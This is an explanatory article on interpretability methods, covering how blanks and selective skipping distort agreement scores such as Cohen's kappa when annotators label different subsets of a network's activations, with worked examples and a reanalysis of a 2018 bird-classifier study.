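# Comparing annotators who labelled different subsets of a neural network's activations

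## Activation labels and the blanks in a label table

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small computing units. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, sometimes by asking people. A researcher shows an annotator the parts of inputs that a unit responds to, and the annotator says what they have in common, such as birds' wings or words related to mathematics. These judgements are subjective, so researchers often ask several people and check how well their answers match.

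Agreement between annotators is easy to check when everyone has labelled every activation. In practice, annotators run out of time, receive different batches, or decline to name a highlighted patch of blurry background. The researcher then has to compare annotators whose sets partly overlap, and the agreement score depends on how the researcher treats the missing labels.

### What the annotator sees

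An activation is a number that measures how strongly one unit, or one learned feature, responds to one input. It is at or near zero when there is little or no response. A learned feature is a unit in an auxiliary network, which researchers train on the original network's internal numbers in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. Auxiliary networks can produce fewer features than the original has units, or more. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) reduces a bird classifier's 4,096 units to five features per species. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expands the 3,584 numbers at one layer of a language model into 16,384 features, of which typically fewer than 1% respond to any given input. With that many features, researchers leave most of the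 describing to language models and use human labels to check the descriptions.

Annotators can't interpret an activation value on its own, so researchers show them the part of the input that caused it. For an image network, software traces the response back to a region of the picture and highlights that region. For a language model, the annotator reads short passages in which the words that activated the feature are highlighted, with darker colours for stronger responses. Kim and colleagues drew 20 passages for each feature, five from each of four bands of activation strength, so that annotators saw weak responses alongside strong ones. Strictly, a label given after reading 20 passages applies to the feature rather than to any one activation, but the record-keeping and arithmetic are the same.

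Before labelling, researchers choose a cutoff and keep only the significant activations, meaning those that contribute enough to the network's output to be worth explaining. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues kept the features that supplied 90% of the evidence for a classification. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) worked with maps of the features that lead a language model to its next word. A strict cutoff left 40 to 80 features per map, and a looser one left about 585. The cutoff affects an annotator's coverage, which is the share of the significant activations that he or she labelled. Someone who labels 50 features has covered more than half of a map of 80 but less than a tenth of a map of 585.

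### What counts as a label

The simplest label is a category from a fixed list. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked an automated system by having two researchers label 40 features "Equivalent", "Shift" or "Break", according to how the inputs that trigger each feature relate to the words it promotes. The researchers also graded how plausible each explanation was on a five-point scale. Grades have an order, so a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and Liu and colleagues could report that the two grades were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features.

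In a grouping task, the annotator has no preset list of labels. They sort activations into sets that seem to show the same thing, and may or may not name the sets. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues collected groupings of bird images this way. *ADAG* (2026) describes how language-model researchers group features by hand into "supernodes" when the features seem to play a similar role. Grouping by hand is slow, and Patel and colleagues cite an estimate of one to two researcher-hours for a single map.

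Annotators can also write free-text names, which tend to be short and repetitive. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 features that a domain expert had named and found only 235 distinct names, averaging just under three words. The name "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, though the expert's side notes tied some of those to algebra and others to scientific writing. Identical names may therefore hide a difference in meaning, and annotators may also choose different words, such as "beak" and "nose", for the same thing. Labels from fixed categories can be compared directly, but a researcher comparing groupings or free text must first decide what counts as a match.

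Many studies combine different forms of label. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) asked five raters to say whether a feature responded to mostly one thing (yes, maybe or no) and to add a short explanation "where applicable". Raters could therefore grade every feature but leave some explanations blank.

### Where blanks come from

A label table has one row per activation and one column per annotator, and each cell holds a label or a blank. Real tables can be mostly blank. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three experts gave final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 of the 16,384 features. Together they labelled 233 features, of which 200 have one label, 20 have two and 13 have all three. The study's counts for pairs of experts imply overlaps of only 16, 18 and 25 features. If the agreement scores for the experts use only the hand labels, they are based on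 those few rows.

Some cells are blank because the researcher gave the activation to one annotator and not to another, usually to save time. *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) distinguishes these blanks from ratings that a study meant to collect and then lost. If the researcher assigned activations at random, you can't infer anything about the activation from the blank. In the study by Kim and colleagues, however, software chose the features for each expert, starting with typical ones and moving on to those where a classifier trained on that expert's earlier labels was least certain. The labelled features are therefore harder than average, and each expert got a different set of hard features.

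Other blanks occur because the annotator ran out of time before reaching an activation in the batch. School testing has a settled convention for this, which the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) describes for its national tests in *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP*. Blanks at the end of a block of questions generally count as not reached, and scorers treat those questions as if the student had never received them. NCES also warns of a slight bias when speed is related to ability. An annotator's speed could matter in a similar way if the quick annotators are also the experienced ones, or the careless ones. If the screen lists the strongest activations first, slow annotators never reach the weak ones, which are probably also the hardest to name.

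A skip is different, because the annotator looked and chose not to answer. NCES assumes this when a blank comes before the student's last answer, and scores it as an intentional omission. In the study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, annotators left between 20% and 40% of the significant activations unnamed in most bird categories. One major reason was that the highlight looked like noise, falling on the edge of the picture or on background. A blank left for that reason is a judgement about the activation, which makes it close to a label. Sometimes, though, the annotator understood the highlight but had too few similar ones to make a group. Those blanks reflect the size of the test set and the instructions, which told annotators not to create concepts for only one or two images.

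The analyst can also create blanks after the labelling is done. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues deleted the groups of fewer than three images that some annotators had made anyway. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), where a language model proposed the labels, the researchers rewrote slightly wrong labels and discarded features whose examples were not coherent. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) excluded features that almost never respond, including from the denominator of the percentage it reports as interpretable. There are good reasons for all of these removals, but a rule that removes odd or incoherent labels may also remove disagreements, and a reader who sees only the cleaned table cannot tell whether it has.

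Blanks left by time limits, skips and clean-up can all carry information, because each may depend on how clear the activation was or on what someone said about it. But all blanks look alike in the table. In 2025, NCES reported in *Results from Additional Quality Control Procedures to Capture Missing Student Responses* that its scanners recorded a question as missing if the student skipped it, but also if the student ticked or circled the oval instead of filling it in. Blanks can also be replaced with labels, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, where experts could press "Unsure" in the early stages and a classifier later assigned those cases a category. Researchers who want to use the reasons for blanks therefore have to record those reasons during labelling.

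### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a blank depends on. Donald Rubin introduced this scheme in a 1976 paper, and the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it with a weighing scale that sometimes fails to give a reading. The scheme also applies fairly easily to activations.

Labels are missing completely at random when every cell has the same chance of being blank. Weight records can have blanks like this when the scale's batteries die. In a labelling study, they occur when a server fault deletes a random tenth of the answers, or when a random draw decides which activations each annotator gets. The remaining labels are a random sample of the full set.

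Labels are "missing at random", a misleading name, when the chance of a blank depends only on things the researcher recorded. For example, annotators might skip many activations from an early layer of the network and few from a late one, while within each layer the skips are unrelated to the label an activation would have received. Because the researcher recorded each activation's layer, they can compare annotators on activations from the same layer.

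Blanks are hardest to handle when labels are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a blank depends on something nobody recorded. For example, an annotator who is confident about heads but unsure where a wing ends and the body begins may leave blank activations that she would have called "wing" if pressed. Her recorded labels then include too few wings, and only the easy ones. Analysing the table alone cannot distinguish this case from the milder one, because the difference depends on the missing labels. The textbook section recommends finding out more about what caused the blanks, or testing how much the result changes under different assumptions about them.

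### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

Observed agreement, written Po, is the share of compared labels that match. Some matches would happen even if neither annotator looked at the screen, so researchers usually apply a chance correction, which rescales the score so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two annotators and a fixed list of categories the standard choice is Cohen's kappa. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019), in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, define it for complete data as

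κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Pe is the agreement to expect if the two people labelled independently. To get Pe, take each category, multiply the share of A's labels that fall in it by the share of B's that do, and add up the products. The top of the fraction is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. A negative kappa means that the annotators matched less often than chance would predict.

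Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two researchers chose the same one of three categories for 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576, which means chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement. They also agreed on whether the explanation passed (a grade of 4 or more) for 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of 0.826. Chance would have produced about 57% agreement here, since there were only two possible answers.

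Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If two annotators agree on 30 wings and 30 heads out of 70 activations, and the ten mismatches split five each way, both use each label half the time, Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.71. If they instead agree on 58 wings and two heads, with the same ten mismatches, both say "wing" 90% of the time, Pe is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.21, although Po is the same. Anything that changes the mix of categories among the compared labels, including a pattern of skipping, can therefore change kappa. This is one reason to distrust the usual verbal scale, on which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". De Raadt and colleagues note that such cut-points are generally considered arbitrary.

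### One hundred activations, two annotators

In an invented example, annotators A and B are given the same 100 significant activations from a bird classifier. They may label each one "wing" or "head", or leave it blank.

| | B: wing | B: head | B: blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wing | 30 | 5 | 8 | 43 |
| A: head | 5 | 30 | 2 | 37 |
| A: blank | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 43 | 37 | 20 | 100 |

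Each annotator has a coverage of 80%. They labelled 70 activations in common and agree on 60 of them, which gives the observed agreement of 0.857 and the kappa of 0.71 worked out above. Many researchers would report only those figures.

Where both annotators gave a label, each said "wing" exactly half the time, but where only one did, the label was "wing" in 16 cases out of 20. If wings and heads were equally likely there, 16 or more wings would turn up about six times in a thousand, so it is hard to believe that the labels are missing completely at random. Something about wings, or about the sort of activations that one annotator calls wings, seems to make the other annotator skip them. If B's skipping depends only on A's label, the researcher can use that label to adjust for it, but if it depends on the label B would have given, the researcher doesn't have the label needed to do so. Ten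 of the activations have no label from either annotator.

Agreement is 60 out of 70 where both annotators gave a label. What should the researcher say about the other 30?

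## A 2018 study that compared only the jointly labelled activations

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared each pair of annotators on only the activations that both had named, and separately reported how much the two sets of named activations overlapped. They gave both figures for each of 12 bird species, so readers can combine them to see how much it matters to leave out activations that only one annotator named.

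The researchers wanted to summarise why an image classifier makes its decisions across a set of test photographs. A summary might show that the classifier usually recognises one species by its eye and wing and another by its eye alone, which could point to a weakness that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. People had to supply the words "eye" and "wing", so the researchers needed to know how much a summary depended on who chose them.

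### From 4,096 units to about two activations per photograph

The classifier could tell apart 200 species of bird. The study used 12 of them, with 44 to 60 photographs each and 691 in total. The small explanation network reduces the classifier's 4,096 units to five features, called x-features, and adds them up with weights to reproduce the classifier's score for one species. It follows a design that Qi, Khorram and Li introduced in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017). Each species has its own explanation network, trained to match the original score, to use few x-features per photograph, and to keep the x-features as independent of each other as possible.

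With the small networks in place, accuracy was unchanged for 11 of the 12 species and slightly higher for the other. The typical error in the score was between 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50.

A photograph's score is a sum of terms, one for each x-feature, and each term is the x-feature's value times its weight. Only positive terms count as evidence for the species. The significant x-features are the smallest set whose terms make up at least 90% of the positive total. Suppose four x-features contribute 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3. The positive total is 10 and the first two add up to 9, so this photograph has two significant activations. Across the 12 species there were 1,502 significant activations, slightly more than two per photograph. The average per photograph ranged from 1.22 for the Northern Fulmar to 2.93 for the Green Jay.

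The 90% cutoff probably produced some of the blanks. The researchers found that a single activation dominated the decision in most photographs, and that the others often seemed too weak to highlight anything recognisable. A 60% cutoff would have kept only the first activation in the example above. Annotators would have had fewer faint highlights to interpret, and their coverage would probably have been higher, but the explanations would have left out more of the evidence.

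### What the five annotators named

Five people did the labelling. For each species, the screen showed all the significant activations at once, without separating them by x-feature. Annotators could sort the activations into groups, name and merge the groups, and move images between them. They could also leave an activation unsorted or discard it as noise, and they didn't have to recognise the species. The researchers chose this layout partly because earlier studies had found that people label faster and more consistently when they see many items together.

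Pooling the annotators' labels did little to reduce the 20% to 40% of activations left blank in most species, since the share that at least one person had named was not much higher than the share a typical annotator had named. The researchers also counted how many annotators had named each activation. The most common count was all five, and the second most common was zero.

This pattern rules out labels missing completely at random. If five people each skipped 30% of the activations independently, all five would label about 17% of them, and fewer than three in a thousand would be skipped by everyone. The annotators must have been responding to something in the activations, presumably how clear the highlights were. The explanation network gives each activation's contribution to the score, which captures some of this, so an analyst could compare annotators on activations with similar contributions.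 Contribution to the score won't explain every skip, because annotators left some activations blank when there were too few similar highlights.

The researchers deleted only a few groups for having fewer than three images, but doing so can remove disagreements from the agreement score. If one annotator put two images in a group called "foot" and another put them under "lower body" with several others, the difference could have counted against their agreement. Once the "foot" group is deleted, those two images are no longer jointly labelled, so they lower the overlap between the annotators and are left out of the agreement score.

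Blanks also affect the summaries that the study set out to produce. Most annotators named every significant activation in fewer than half of the photographs, although they named at least one in the vast majority. One annotator's summary lists "eye" alone as the explanation for 88% of the Black-capped Vireo photographs, and the researchers take this to mean that the network used only the eye area. By their definition, an unnamed activation should appear in an explanation as "other", but the printed summaries contain no such entry. A photograph listed under "eye" may therefore have a second significant activation that the annotator left blank, in which case the network also used something else.

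An unnamed activation could be given the most common label among the named activations of the same x-feature, but judging by the study's figures, that label would often be wrong. Averaged over annotators, the most common group for each x-feature accounted for only 37% of the named activations in the Common Tern and 77% in the Red-winged Blackbird, the highest share. The unnamed activations are probably harder to classify than the named ones, so guesses about them would be wrong even more often.

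### Matching one annotator's groups to another's

The researchers first matched groups by the activations in them, ignoring the groups' names. They used D-family matching, a method from *Comparing Two Clusterings Using Matchings between Clusters of Clusters* (Cazals, Mazauric and colleagues, 2019), which was available as a research report from 2017.

The method starts by drawing an intersection graph. Each group is a dot, with the two annotators' groups on opposite sides. A line joins two groups if they share at least one activation, and its weight is the number they share. Activations that only one annotator labelled don't count towards any weight, so the weights add up to the number of jointly labelled activations.

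Next, the analyst divides the dots into separate sets and discards the lines between sets. Within a set, it must be possible to get from any dot to any other by following at most D lines. The best division is the one that meets this limit and keeps the most total weight. With D = 1, a set can hold at most one group from each annotator, so the matching is one-to-one. With D = 2, one annotator's "wing" can match both "open wing" and "closed wing" in the other's.

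Finally, the analyst divides the weight of the remaining lines by the number of jointly labelled activations. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues call the result the agreement between the two annotators and interpret it as the share of activations that can be translated from one grouping to the other.

A 2019 workshop version of the paper by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues includes a drawing of how a real pair of annotators grouped activations, with the size of each group. One annotator sorted 69 activations into "wing" (34), "eye" (13), "beak" (12), "head" (5) and "head & wing" (5). The other sorted 63 into "open wing" (28), "eye" (20), "nose" (7), "beak" (4) and "lower body" (4). The weights on the lines between their groups add up to 56, so the two annotators had 56 labelled activations in common. Only the first annotator named another 13, and only the second named another seven, which makes 76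 labelled activations in total.

One-to-one matching pairs the first annotator's "wing" with the second's "open wing" (23 shared activations), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "beak" with "nose" (7), which covers 42 of the 56 activations. If a label can be split across several matches, the first annotator's "wing" also matches the second's "lower body", "beak" also matches "beak", and "head" and "head & wing" both match "eye". These extra matches cover another 12 activations, leaving two unmatched.

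| | One-to-one (D = 1) | With splits (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched activations | 42 | 54 |
| Share of the 56 that both named | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Share of the 76 that either named | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The study's agreement scores correspond to the middle row. In the bottom row, the 20 activations that only one person named count as failures to match.

With one-to-one matching, if one person separates open wings from closed ones and the other doesn't, the smaller of the two wing groups will go unmatched, even though both people may see the same things in the images. D = 2 allows for such differences but may be too lenient, and larger values of D are more lenient still. *Exploration and characterization of energy landscapes* (Cazals, 2019), a set of course slides, gives an example that divides 5,000 data points into 20 groups and then into 50. Matching with D = 3 keeps 4,068 of the points, and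 D = 4 keeps all 5,000.

The D = 2 agreement can be perfect even when annotators disagree. In the invented example of the 100 activations, annotators A and B chose different labels for ten of the 70 that both had labelled. Each of A's two groups shares activations with each of B's, so any group can be reached from any other within two steps. All four groups can therefore go into one set, and the D = 2 agreement is 70 out of 70. One-to-one matching gives 60 out of 70, which is the observed agreement. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues describe D = 2 as allowing one group to split into several, and their drawn example shows this, but the formal definition also allows cases like this one, where both of A's groups overlap both of B's.

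The D = 1 score is also easier to compute, because a standard algorithm quickly finds the best one-to-one matching. Cazals and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Their approximate methods for general graphs may miss the best division and so give a score that is too low. For both reasons, the D = 1 score is easier to interpret.

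### Agreement of 0.78, or about 0.62

The researchers compared all ten pairs of the five annotators on every species. Comparing pairs keeps more data than using only the activations that all five people had named, but each pair's score then comes from a slightly different set of activations.

The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of activations that both annotators labelled divided by the number that at least one of them labelled. It averaged 0.79. Agreement on the jointly labelled activations averaged 0.78 for D = 1 and 0.91 for D = 2. The researchers considered these scores reasonably high and saw reason for optimism about developing a common vocabulary for explanations.

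Multiplying agreement by the Jaccard index converts it to a share of all the activations that either person labelled, rather than only those both labelled. For a single pair this is exact, because the number of jointly labelled activations cancels out. In the example above, 42/56 × 56/76 = 42/76. Multiplying the study's averages gives about 0.62 for D = 1 and 0.72 for D = 2.

| Species | Jaccard index | Agreement where both named (D = 1) | Approximate agreement where either named (D = 1) |
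|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged Blackbird | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Brewer Blackbird | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Green Jay | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Black Tern | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The denominator can also change which species has the higher agreement. Among activations that both annotators named, they agreed slightly more on the Brewer Blackbird than on the Green Jay. When the denominator also includes activations that only one annotator named, agreement is higher for the Green Jay, because its annotators had more activations in common.

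Multiplying averages is only approximate, because the average of ten products usually differs from the product of two averages. The true figure would be higher than 0.62 if the pairs with the most overlap also agreed the most, and lower if they agreed the least. The error is small in this study. Within a species, it can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is at most 0.013, for the Elegant Tern. Multiplying the averages for each species and then averaging the results gives 0.62 and 0.73, almost the same as before.

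Pairs of annotators also differed widely. D = 1 agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 for the Green Jay, and the Jaccard index ranged from 0.58 to 0.91 for the Elegant Tern. For a pair near the bottom of that Jaccard range, the agreement score leaves out about two-fifths of the activations that at least one of them named, so it covers much less of the material than the average suggests.

The study reports the Jaccard index next to the agreement score, which helps keep readers from making too much of high agreement on a small shared subset. If one annotator labels 100 activations and another labels only the 20 plainest of them, they might agree perfectly on those 20, but the index would be 0.2. The index doesn't account for activations that both annotators skipped, so readers also need the coverage figures, which the study reports.

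Neither the index nor the agreement score measures how the annotators would have labelled the activations that one of them left out, which make up about a fifth of the activations that at least one of them labelled. They would probably have agreed less on these, because they often skipped highlights that were hard to interpret. The figure of 0.62 counts all of these activations as mismatches, which understates agreement, because some of the missing labels would surely have matched.

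The 0.78 figure shows whether two people who both recognise something in a highlight tend to recognise the same thing. The 0.62 is also needed to judge whether a second annotator would confirm the first one's labels, because a label is unconfirmed if the second person could not give one. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and two people who each put most activations into one large group will match fairly well whatever they saw. The Jaccard index has the same limitation, since two people who each name most of the activations are bound to overlap.

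### Whether matched groups had matching names

After matching the groups by their contents, the researchers compared the names. They counted two names as exactly compatible if the words meant the same thing in context, as with "beak" and "nose". Subset compatibility was a looser standard that only required one name to describe part of what the other described, as with "open wing" and "wing", or "wing" and "wing and eye". They weighted each pair of matched groups by the number of activations the groups shared.

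Exact compatibility averaged 0.57 and subset compatibility 0.98 with one-to-one matching. With D = 2, they averaged 0.53 and 0.97. The incompatible names included clear conflicts, such as "tail" and "wing", and vague names that would be hard to match with anything, such as "multiple parts captured".

Exact compatibility averaged 0.98 for the Red-winged Blackbird but only 0.35 for the Black-capped Vireo, where it ranged from 0 to 1 across pairs. The one-to-one agreement for the vireo was 0.86, so annotators could evidently sort its images in much the same way and still describe the groups differently. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues concluded that the exact meanings of the words were not consistent across annotators "and should not be trusted", but that the broader relationships between the words were more consistent.

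The subset score of 0.98 overstates how well the annotators agreed, because the rule is easy to satisfy. An annotator who writes "wing and eye" is compatible with one who writes "wing" and with another who writes "eye", although those two disagree with each other. Broad names therefore raise the score without making the explanations more precise.

The comparison of names also covers fewer activations than the agreement score, because it includes only those in groups that the method had already matched. Multiplying 0.57 by the earlier 0.62 gives a rough estimate of 0.35, which means that two annotators put about a third of the activations that either annotator had named into matching groups with equivalent names.

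## How skipped activations distort agreement scores

The annotators in the study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues agreed on 78% of the activations that both had named, but nobody knows how often they would have agreed on the rest. An invented example can include the missing labels, so it can show how much a pattern of skipping raises or lowers the score.

### When annotators skip the hard activations

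Suppose a network has 100 significant activations, and any two annotators would agree on 90% of the 60 easy ones and half of the 40 hard ones. If both annotators labelled everything, they would agree on 54 easy activations and 20 hard ones, so the true agreement is 0.74.

Suppose each annotator labels 95% of the easy activations and 50% of the hard ones, and that within each kind they skip independently of each other. The chance that both label a given activation is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) if it is easy and 25% if it is hard.

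| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Jointly labelled | 54.2 | 10 | 64.2 |
| Agreed | 48.7 | 5 | 53.7 |
| Agreement where both labelled | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The score rises from 0.74 to 0.84 although neither person's judgement has changed. Hard activations make up 40% of the full set but only 16% of the jointly labelled set. Medical researchers call the same problem spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that leaving out patients with ambiguous scans can limit a study to the clear cases at either extreme.

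A short formula gives the size of the error. Let w be the chance that both annotators label an activation and a the chance that they would agree on it. The score on jointly labelled activations then differs from the true agreement by about

Cov(w, a) / mean(w)

where Cov(w, a), the covariance, is positive if the activations that people tend to label are also the ones they tend to agree on. Here it is 0.063, the mean of w is 0.64, and the error is 0.10.

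Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to the error. Each annotator in the example labelled 77 of the 100 activations. If they had each skipped 23 at random, they would have had about 59 in common and the score would still have averaged 0.74. The score can also be too low. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the features the experts labelled by hand were harder than average, so agreement on them was probably lower than it would be on features in general.

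Multiplying the score by the Jaccard index, as in the previous section, overcorrects. About 90 activations have at least one label, so the product is 53.7 out of 90, or 0.60, well below the true 0.74. A later section covers better corrections. Adding annotators increases the distortion if the researcher keeps only the activations that everyone labelled. With five annotators who skip in the same way, about 48 activations remain, only one of them hard, and agreement on those is 0.89.

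### Evidence that people skip what they find hard

Interpretability studies rarely record enough to test this assumption, but studies in other fields have tested it. *Double or Nothing* (2014) reports nine experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with tasks such as labelling images and transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 workers did the task in the ordinary way, 35 had an "I'm not sure" option, and 35 could also state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and *Double or Nothing* concludes that they tended to skip the harder questions. Unlike the ordinary group, however, they lost their whole bonus if they got a test question wrong, so some of the improvement may reflect greater care.

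Pay also affects whether annotators skip the activations they find difficult. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, point out that workers need to be paid for choosing "unsure", since otherwise they would rather guess. An annotator who feels obliged to label every activation will guess at the difficult ones, and those guesses will lower the agreement score.

Letting annotators skip items they are unsure about can raise measured agreement. In *Decomposing Generalization*, Govindarajan, Van Durme and White (2019) asked crowd workers yes-or-no questions about words in sentences, such as whether a noun refers to a particular thing, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Ten people judged each word. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate kappa at the bottom and top of the confidence scale. Kappa was higher at the top for all six questions,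 rising from 0.21 to 0.77 for the question about particular things and from −0.02 to 0.22 for the question with the smallest gain. If unsure workers had been free to leave blanks, the remaining answers would have come mostly from the upper end of the scale. The effect of actual skipping would be smaller than these gaps, because the two estimates describe the extremes of the scale.

Studies rarely have labels for the items they excluded, but two Italian experiments do. The government's research evaluation agency tested whether citation-based scores matched peer review, and it dropped articles for which the citation formula was inconclusive. Two reviewers had scored many of those articles anyway. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, measured the reviewers' agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.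 In the first experiment, kappa was 0.19 on the excluded articles and 0.28 on the rest. In the second it was 0.20 and 0.24, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even in the first experiment, the exclusions barely changed overall agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for all the articles and 0.28 without the excluded ones, which made up about 17% of the sample. So excluding harder items can have little effect on kappa if they are few and not much harder than the rest. In the invented example, the excluded items are numerous and much harder.

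US courts rely on forensic studies in which examiners decide whether two fingerprints, or two bullets, came from the same source. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found that examiners left blank 0.2% of their assigned comparisons in one fingerprint study and 27.5% in a palm-print study. They estimated the share at about 35% in a study of bullets and cartridges by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory.

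The palm-print study gave each examiner 75 comparisons and asked how difficult each one was. Of the comparisons they answered, examiners rated 910 as very easy and 545 as very difficult. In seven cases they rated the difficulty but gave no decision, and all seven ratings were moderate or very difficult. Khan and Carriquiry take this as evidence that examiners skipped hard comparisons. This evidence is weak because the original researchers declined to release the skipped comparisons, and the set may have contained more easy comparisons than hard ones.

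Khan and Carriquiry also looked at who left the blanks. Of 197 examiners, 49 left more than half of their comparisons unanswered. Of those 49, 14 (29%) worked outside the United States, compared with 19% of the whole group, a gap that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners outside the United States had made half of the study's false identifications, though they were only 18% of the participants. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories, another group that the study had linked to errors, were also more likely to leave most of their comparisons blank (a pattern that would arise by chance about 3% of the time), but two other traits linked to errors showed no such pattern. The examiners who made more mistakes may therefore also have skipped more comparisons, which would make the published error rates too low.

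An error rate calculated only from the answers given can be too low if examiners tend to skip comparisons they would get wrong. In one simulation of a bullet study, 173 examiners had 20 comparisons each, and about 18% of the answers were missing. When examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong, the error rate among the answers was 0.7%, the figure the FBI and Ames study had published. With no blanks it would have been 3.6%. The simulation shows only that such a gap is possible. In the data the FBI and Ames researchers later released, every false identification came from an examiner who had left nothing blank.

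Examiners can also avoid a hard decision by answering "inconclusive" instead of leaving a blank. Forensic studies almost always score that answer as correct, which lowers the error rate. Annotators of activations can do something similar by choosing a vague name, such as "multiple parts captured", which one person wrote in the bird study.

Taken together, these studies make it likely that skipping inflates agreement on activations too, though none of them can say by how much.

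### When annotators skip one category more than another

Kappa depends on how common the categories are, as the first section showed, so skipping can distort it even if every category is equally easy to label. Suppose 80 activations show wings and 20 show heads, and each annotator independently names the right part 90% of the time. For either part, two annotators then give the same label 82% of the time (81% both right, 1% both wrong).

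| Skipping | Jointly labelled | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 wings, 20 heads | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Each skips half the wings | 20 wings, 20 heads | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Each skips half the heads | 80 wings, 5 heads | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Skipping the common category evens out the mix of labels, which lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. Skipping the rare category does the reverse. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, partly attribute their low kappa to a lopsided mix of answers. A reader who sees only the kappas above might conclude that the third pair of annotators was much less reliable than the second. The effect of this kind of skipping also depends on how a version of kappa handles blanks, as the next section explains.

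The researcher can detect it by comparing the mix of categories among the jointly labelled activations with the mix among those that only one person labelled. In the first section's example of 100 activations, wings made up 50% of the first group and 80% of the second. The comparison leaves out activations that both people skipped, so it can fail to reveal a category that everybody avoids.

A study's exclusions can remove a category completely. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* compared the model's warnings with those of a reference program, but left out 17 of 101 patients because the program had found no serious interaction. Exact agreement on the other 84 was 65.5%. In the worst case, with all 17 counted as disagreements, it would fall to 54.5%. The researchers could not recalculate how well the model recognised harmless combinations,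 because their table had no category for them. Similarly, an interpretability study that removes "noise" activations before comparing annotators cannot measure how well they recognise noise.

### When pairs of annotators share different activations

Researchers often use pairwise agreement scores to find the annotator who disagrees most with the others. That works only if the pairs labelled similar activations. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are equally good at labelling the easy and hard activations from the first example. Ana and Ben have 50 labelled activations in common, 45 of them easy, and their agreement is 0.86. Ana and Carla also have 50 in common, but only 25 are easy, and their agreement is 0.70. Carla looks like the weak annotator because she attempted more of the hard activations.

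Scoring easy and hard activations separately would show that she is no less reliable than the other annotators, since both pairs agree on 90% of the easy activations and 50% of the hard ones. Comparing the pairs only on activations that all three annotators labelled would also show this, if there are enough of them.

Annotators often have too few labelled features in common to measure their agreement precisely. One pair of experts in the study by Kim and colleagues shared only 16 hand-labelled features. If two people agree on 12 features out of 16, the score is 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval for their true agreement runs from about 0.48 to 0.93. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two researchers labelled the same 40 features and agreed on 70% of them, which gives an interval of roughly 53% to 83%. The margin is wider for kappa because it involves dividing by 1 − Pe, so the true value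 behind their kappa of 0.576 could plausibly be anything from about 0.4 to 0.8.

Small overlaps don't bias the average score, but they exaggerate the gap between the best and worst pairs. If ten pairs all had a true agreement of 0.75 and each shared 16 activations, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 0.3. Kappa is affected further, because the researcher must also estimate how often each person uses each category. Govindarajan and colleagues let people label as many or as few items as they liked, and used a statistical model partly because such estimates are unreliable for people who label only a few. If the activations two annotators share are all wings and both label every one "wing", chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

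Researchers should therefore report the number of jointly labelled activations, and preferably an interval, beside every pairwise score.

### When heavily labelled activations count for more

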